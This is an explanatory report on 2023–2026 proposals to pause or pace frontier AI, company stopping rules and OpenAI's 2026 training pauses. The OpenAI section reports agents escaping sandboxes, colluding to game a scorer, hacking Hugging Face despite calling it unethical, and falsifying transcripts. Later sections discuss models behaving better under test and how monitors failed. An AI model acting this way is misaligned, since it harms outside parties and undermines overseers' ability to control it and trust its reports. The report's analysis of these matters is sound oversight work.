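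Among AI companies, Anthropic has taken the most visible steps. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on model welfare, meaning the possible interests of AI systems. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, after one of them showed what the company called apparent distress in tests. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. The interviews are subject to the gaming problem, because Anthropic trains the models that answer. Keeping the weights preserves the option of restoring a model later, and doesn't depend on believing what the model says.

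These measures require few resources and are easy to reverse, so they are reasonable even if the chance that Claude can suffer is small. But they do not limit which models Anthropic can train, and no outside body can require the company to keep them.

Suleyman wants companies to avoid building AI that seems conscious. Such a rule would be easier to check than a ban on conscious AI, because testers could observe a model's behavior. But a developer could comply by training a model to deny having feelings, and that denial would be no better evidence of whether the model has feelings than a claim to have them.

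## Calls to pause or slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Most people who want to slow frontier AI worry about what it could do to humans. Their proposals since 2023 range from a ban with no end date to a two-week wait, and some come from people who run AI companies.

### What each call would stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter to AI laboratories. Its signatories asked them to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

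No leading laboratory announced a pause after the March 2023 open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. The limit would also have been hard to enforce, because developers can't know exactly how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. A compute threshold, which is a legal limit on the computation used in training, is easier to check.

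The same institute published a second statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in a newsletter.

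This statement includes a condition for restarting development but names nobody to decide when scientists agree. The 2015 summit on embryo editing left the same gap. The proposed ban applies only to the finished product, so companies could still build almost everything that leads up to it, just as a ban on mirror bacteria alone would let laboratories make their components.

Employees of the AI companies made the next large appeal. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and elsewhere signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development"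 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). As The Decoder points out, they wanted the ability to slow development if necessary but did not yet call for a slowdown, so people who disagree about slowing down could sign the same text.

Politicians soon took up the idea. Gottheimer was one of the first members of Congress to back the employees (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged coordinated pacing in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders added his own call that month, having already proposed a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. Companies could still train models in existing data centres under such a moratorium, so it would slow AI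 only as they ran short of computing power.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published essays on pacing in September and November 2026. They are the most detailed of these proposals.

| Call | What it would stop | For how long | What would let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period, which laboratories were to spend on shared safety rules |
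| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed end | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright; companies would advance more slowly | No fixed end | Outside evaluators confirm that safeguards are adequate |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones; training or releasing models that pass set capability levels | 60 to 90 days per model at first; no fixed time for the capability levels | The wait ends, or safety and security catch up |

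The word "pacing" covers very different policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers it to a pause, after which he thinks developers could resume in a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is OpenAI's July incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

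The plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, roughly the access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. They would also study how it trains its models as well as the finished products, because a company could otherwise hide fast training behind a slow release schedule. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with evaluators.

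Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, since competitors who agree to delay their products closely resemble a cartel. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that their compliance can be verified.

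In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and undergo outside testing. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

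The newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a significantly better model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A regulator could lengthen the wait.

A hypothetical example shows why a fixed wait between generations of models could matter. Suppose the first generation takes 120 days to build, and each generation helps build the next in half the time. The build times (120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on) would total less than 240 days for any number of generations. Over ten generations, a 60-day wait between each would add 540 days, while a 14-day wait would add 126.

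The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait for the AI Futures Project. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls both figures highly uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If the law covered only "significantly" better models, a company might avoid the wait by making many modest upgrades.

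Anthropic has started with less than it wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its main steps, which Amodei describes as experiments:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead.
- It has postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest.
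- It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid acceleration, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. In his model, the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is much harsher. It assumes that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI, which Häggström considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

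Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down doesn't help and the driver has to stop. But a slower driver has more time to brake if the edge becomes visible before the car reaches it. Whether slowing AI development would help therefore depends on whether tests can reveal a dangerous model in time, which Amodei's evaluators would also need to do.

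### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which later government statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

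- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished success.

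In October, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

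Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It does not limit how fast companies may advance or how they may use AI to build AI, give any outside body the power to stop a training run, or set a penalty for a bad audit. It could still help pace AI development later, since an agreed limit is useless unless someone inside the companies checks compliance.

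### Why two labs race when both would rather slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In a version with two labs, each chooses whether to slow down or race. The first number for each outcome is how good it is for lab A, and the second is how good it is for lab B.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
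|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down.

If inspectors catch a racing lab with probability *p*, and a lab that is caught faces a penalty *F*, racing is worth 4 − *pF* against a lab that slows and 2 − *pF* against a lab that races. Slowing is better in both cases when *pF* is greater than 1. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must exceed 4, the lab's entire payoff from racing alone. If the lab is certain to be caught, a penalty just above 1 is enough.

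The accord's auditors may raise *p*, but *F* is close to zero unless customers, investors or courts punish a company that fails its audit. Amodei's November proposal would raise both by embedding evaluators and letting a government block a model.

Labs also deal with each other repeatedly. A lab that breaks an agreement gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but it loses 1 in every later round if the other lab races from then on. The agreement holds without any penalty if each lab can see what the other is doing and values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this reasoning fails if one round of racing gives a permanent lead, and recursive self-improvement makes that more likely.

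The payoffs may also overstate the gain from racing alone. A company that thinks racing could end in catastrophe might value that outcome at 2.5 instead of 4. Its best response would then be to slow if its competitor slows, and still to race if its competitor races. Such companies need proof that the others are slowing, but no penalties. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all welcomed Amodei's September essay within hours, which might mean that they see the race this way. This is weak evidence, because each lab in the original game also wants its competitor to slow down and so has reason to praise the idea.

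### Objections to slowing down

One objection to a pause is that nobody knows what to do with the time. Amodei thought this about the 2023 letter. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

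This is a good reason to think research on AI behaviour would gain more from a slowdown today, but it is less convincing for everything else the 2023 signatories wanted. Governments and companies could have written audit rules, trained inspectors and improved security without more powerful models. More than three years later, the accord's signatories were still promising to hire outside auditors.

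One objection to slowing AI development is that China would catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hopes for an extra year or two, which the United States could not gain by giving up its lead alone. Amodei therefore proposes slowing China as well, by tightening export controls on advanced chips, and seeking an agreement with it where possible.

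Lifland thinks making AI safe will require many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Export controls might provide enough time if the problem takes one year to solve, but almost certainly not if it takes ten.

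A follower may also slow down when the leader does, because copying a published method or learning from a competitor's model is easier than inventing something new. The United States would then lose less by slowing down, but nobody has measured how much less.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected in a 2023 essay that computing power would pile up during a pause. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. Suppose the largest run a company can afford grows fourfold each year. After a six-month halt, its next run could be twice the size of the last. Without the halt, the company would have reached that size at about the same time, after training and studying several models in between. A halt could therefore gain little time and make the next step more abrupt.

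The objection is strong against a short pause that covers only training. A government could avoid most of the problem by also restricting chips, or by raising the permitted training size in steps when the pause ends. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at set capability levels. Inspectors could measure computing power, but experts haven't agreed on a test for whether a model is safe enough.

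**People would die waiting for the benefits.** Amodei favours slowing down, but he feels this strongly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. A slowdown aimed at the most capable models would delay only some of these benefits, because doctors and scientists could still use existing models, but the delayed benefits might include the most valuable discoveries.

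Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay that a pause could become indefinite, and that maintaining it worldwide might require an intrusive global authority. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so he has a commercial interest in faster progress. The October 2025 statement is open to his objection because it has no end date and one of its conditions depends on public opinion. The objection applies much less to a waiting period that expires automatically, although a regulator with the power to extend it might do so repeatedly.

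Past research pauses give mixed evidence on whether a temporary halt to AI development would become indefinite. Biologists ended the recombinant DNA moratorium after about seven months, as planned. American suspensions of funding for gain-of-function research have lasted longer, and the government missed its deadline for a replacement policy after the suspension that began in 2025. A pause is most likely to become indefinite when the people who can end it have no deadline and are not blamed for the benefits lost.

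**Companies should not set their own limits.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules, because Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has, and Anthropic can revise its promises when they become inconvenient.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are judging. He expects them to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts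 before the energy company collapsed.

In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by calling for a law that would let the government, not the company, block a model. But until Congress passes one, Karpf's description is accurate, because Anthropic chose how long to wait and can end the experiment. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced these steps, according to Parekh, so investors apparently did not expect them to cost much.

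A federal AI law is now more likely because Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. However, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may be unreceptive.

### When restraint is worth its cost

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in late 2025, argued in essays published earlier that year that a society developing AI needs three abilities: making progress on safety, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when the risk is too great. These depend on each other, since holding back is of little use if safety research stands still, and people who can't judge the risk will hold back at the wrong times.

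Carlsmith also describes a "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to speed up safety research but are not yet able or inclined to overpower people. On this view, slowing down is most useful then, because each extra month produces more safety research than it would have earlier. This supports Amodei's contrast between 2023 and 2026, and suggests that a company that slows down should keep using its best models for safety work, as Anthropic's 14-day wait allows.

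By a rough calculation, delaying advanced AI by a year would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by at least 0.4 percentage points. This counts only people alive today and assumes that advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The delay would then result in 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, while the catastrophe would kill about 8 billion people.

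Someone who puts the risk at 10% might easily believe that a well-used year could reduce it by that much, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, because even eliminating the risk would not be a large enough reduction. The calculation also assumes that the year is spent on safety. If the delay mainly let a less careful developer take the lead, the risk could rise, and the expected deaths from that higher risk would add to those from the delay itself.

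### What the public wants

Americans generally favour slowing AI down, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) paraphrases these results, and the exact wording of the questions may have affected them.

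Earlier polls gave people more specific choices. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The slowdown in this question is a side effect of something people already like. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and the 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence under some conditions and people who would never accept it. None of these questions covered what people would give up for a slowdown, such as a new medicine or a lead over China.

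Voters have imposed some limits on data centres, which house the chips used to train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of these votes. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

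These limits have legal force, unlike the open letters and the accord. But opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of whether voters fear AI itself. A company could satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power and using less water, and still build a data centre that trains the same models.

The votes also leave existing data centres running and apply only to the places that held them. When Somerville refused a permit to the Genetics Institute, the company set up in Boston instead. Companies have even more choice about where to build a data centre, because its users can be thousands of miles away. Local votes would noticeably slow frontier AI only if so many places refused data centres that companies struggled to find land and power, or if state governments adopted the same limits.

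## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 and company rules on when to stop

OpenAI halted parts of its research twice between July and October 2026, both times after its AI agents got out of test or training environments. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with little human direction.

### The July incident

On 8 July, OpenAI started a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet and from the other agents. It had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. By mistake, some tasks were impossible.

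*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. They spent most of their effort trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments that the others could learn from. By 11 July, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in.

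The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face noticed and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026).

Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine its plans for preventing another attack. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the three evaluated, though only on a small scale. Staff rely on records like these when deciding whether to stop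 a system.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it kept running

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score.

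OpenAI's second stated reason for the pause was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety policy. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until OpenAI had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

The company also widened its monitoring. Before July it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools. Under the new procedure, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is short compared with an attack of two and a half days, so the wider coverage probably matters more than the speed. Monitoring also takes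 a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what it takes to run the models being monitored.

The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

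OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Nine days later, a research agent working on an information search got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But the mechanism for stopping the agent failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

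OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to pause again in future. It abandoned the training run that had produced the escape, even though that run already penalised such behaviour, and planned a new one with more preventive measures.

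On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

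| | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; other work for longer | Smaller training runs; products on sale | OpenAI decided that the work met its new security rules |
| 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached an outside service | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | ChatGPT and developers' access to released models | OpenAI was confident in its added safeguards |
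| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The model's release | Products on sale; work on other models | OpenAI released a later version instead |

In November OpenAI described more permanent controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the controls cover research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet anyway. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output should end within 35 seconds, not counting the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act.

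OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This extends staged deployment to the period before customers get a model. Safeguards are needed then because models can do harm during internal tests, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### How company policies define a stopping point

AI companies usually define a stopping point by naming a dangerous capability, choosing tests that should show when a model is close to having it, and listing the safeguards that such a model needs. They pause if those safeguards are not ready. For example, a company might decide that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs filters on its answers and strong protection against theft of its weights. If a new model appears to have this ability in tests and the filters don't work, the company holds the model back or stops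 training.

A company rule on when to stop has an advantage over a fixed moratorium, because developers can keep working while a model is safe and know in advance what would end a pause. Its success depends on the company choosing the right danger to test for, testing for it well and following the rule even when that costs money.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them, and to test for dangerous capabilities at least each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. It allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

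Later versions gave the company more discretion. From October 2024, Anthropic could use temporary measures if it judged them as protective as the required safeguards. It could also lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. But it still promised to restrict its models, and if necessary pause training, when neither the safeguards nor adequate temporary measures were available. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for another obligation in the policy. Once a model passed a certain capability threshold, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that the risk was under control. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does.

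In version 3, which took effect in early 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to slow or stop on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about the change between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin listed the change among the company's failures. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, and argued more generally that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

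Amodei's argument has some force, since a careful company that stops alone may only give a careless one the lead. But this risk was already obvious in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise, and people who relied on the promise had no say when the company withdrew it. Anthropic can also withdraw the 14-day wait it imposed on itself in November 2026.

As written, OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is stricter than Google DeepMind's. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy uses tests that raise an alert when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The company then writes a response plan, which "may" include holding back the model or its further development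 until protections are adequate. Google DeepMind could therefore follow its policy without ever pausing development.

Astra was the first public test of OpenAI's stricter rule. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical. It then wrote new security requirements and paused only the work that did not meet them. It launched GPT-6 Astra about a month later. These steps were roughly what the policy called for, but OpenAI itself identified the danger, wrote the standard and decided when it had met that standard. The policy also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

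Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly for this law, applies to released models but only "in some cases" to models the company uses internally. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding rules on internal use. Companies can more easily change promises they leave out of the framework the law requires.

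### Whether tests would detect the danger

A company that promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous has to be able to tell when that happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In February, Anthropic had called this risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

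In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

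If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as Anthropic trains better models, and people will have to rely on the tests for warning. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they might have reached a different view with more access. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

One reason to doubt the tests is that models may recognise them and behave better than usual. METR (2026) raised this problem in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the tests catch 80% of such models and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2%. If models recognise the tests and the detection rate falls to 20%, a clean result lowers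 the chance only to about 8%, so a company that stopped because of a 10% risk would have little reason to continue.

Tests for whether AI can automate AI research have a different weakness, which is that they are less useful once models score near the top. Anthropic's models were doing so in February, so the company based its conclusion that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic then changed the threshold before its August report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

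Outsiders cannot easily settle this. METR had much more access for its November assessment than for the October review, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a reasonable worry about research methods. Readers still have to trust METR's summary of evidence they can't see.

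Companies can also overlook a missing safeguard, and a rule to pause when one is missing has no effect until someone notices. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests. A small group of staff used a model built for long tasks and ran into failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures. Limited use by staff revealed the problems while few people were exposed to them, but only after the model had misbehaved.

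### How far the pauses support self-regulation

The two pauses show that a leading AI company can stop some of its most valuable research for days or weeks, even under competitive pressure, without collapsing or shutting down its products. OpenAI had customers and close rivals, unlike the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, who had no product to sell.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, but it has not published figures. The pauses may have cost less than they seem to, because chips that are not training a model can often serve customers instead. Siddiqui reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. An eleven-day halt also does not show that OpenAI would accept a six-month halt, during which a competitor could release a better model.

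OpenAI paused training after its agents had got out, whereas company policies are supposed to trigger a stop before that happens. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it is better evidence that a company will act on a warning. The company gave up little income, though, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had a newer version ready within about two months.

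Other companies did not follow. After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in July and August Anthropic disclosed three cases, among more than 141,000 test runs, in which its models had left a test environment and reached real systems on the internet. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic attributed the escapes to a configuration error by a testing partner and paused some non-essential training.

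The public learned of OpenAI's September pause five days after it began, and OpenAI alone decided when it had enough safeguards to resume. METR and Redwood could check what the agents had done in July, but nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of either restart.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

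Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, people who relied on its public statements knew of at most a third of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published. Both sides may be right, since OpenAI could have under-reported a problem that all the laboratories share.

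The state relies on two general laws rather than a rule about AI. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the other lets a court stop a "public nuisance", an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations he is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could instead count every misleading statement or affected customer.

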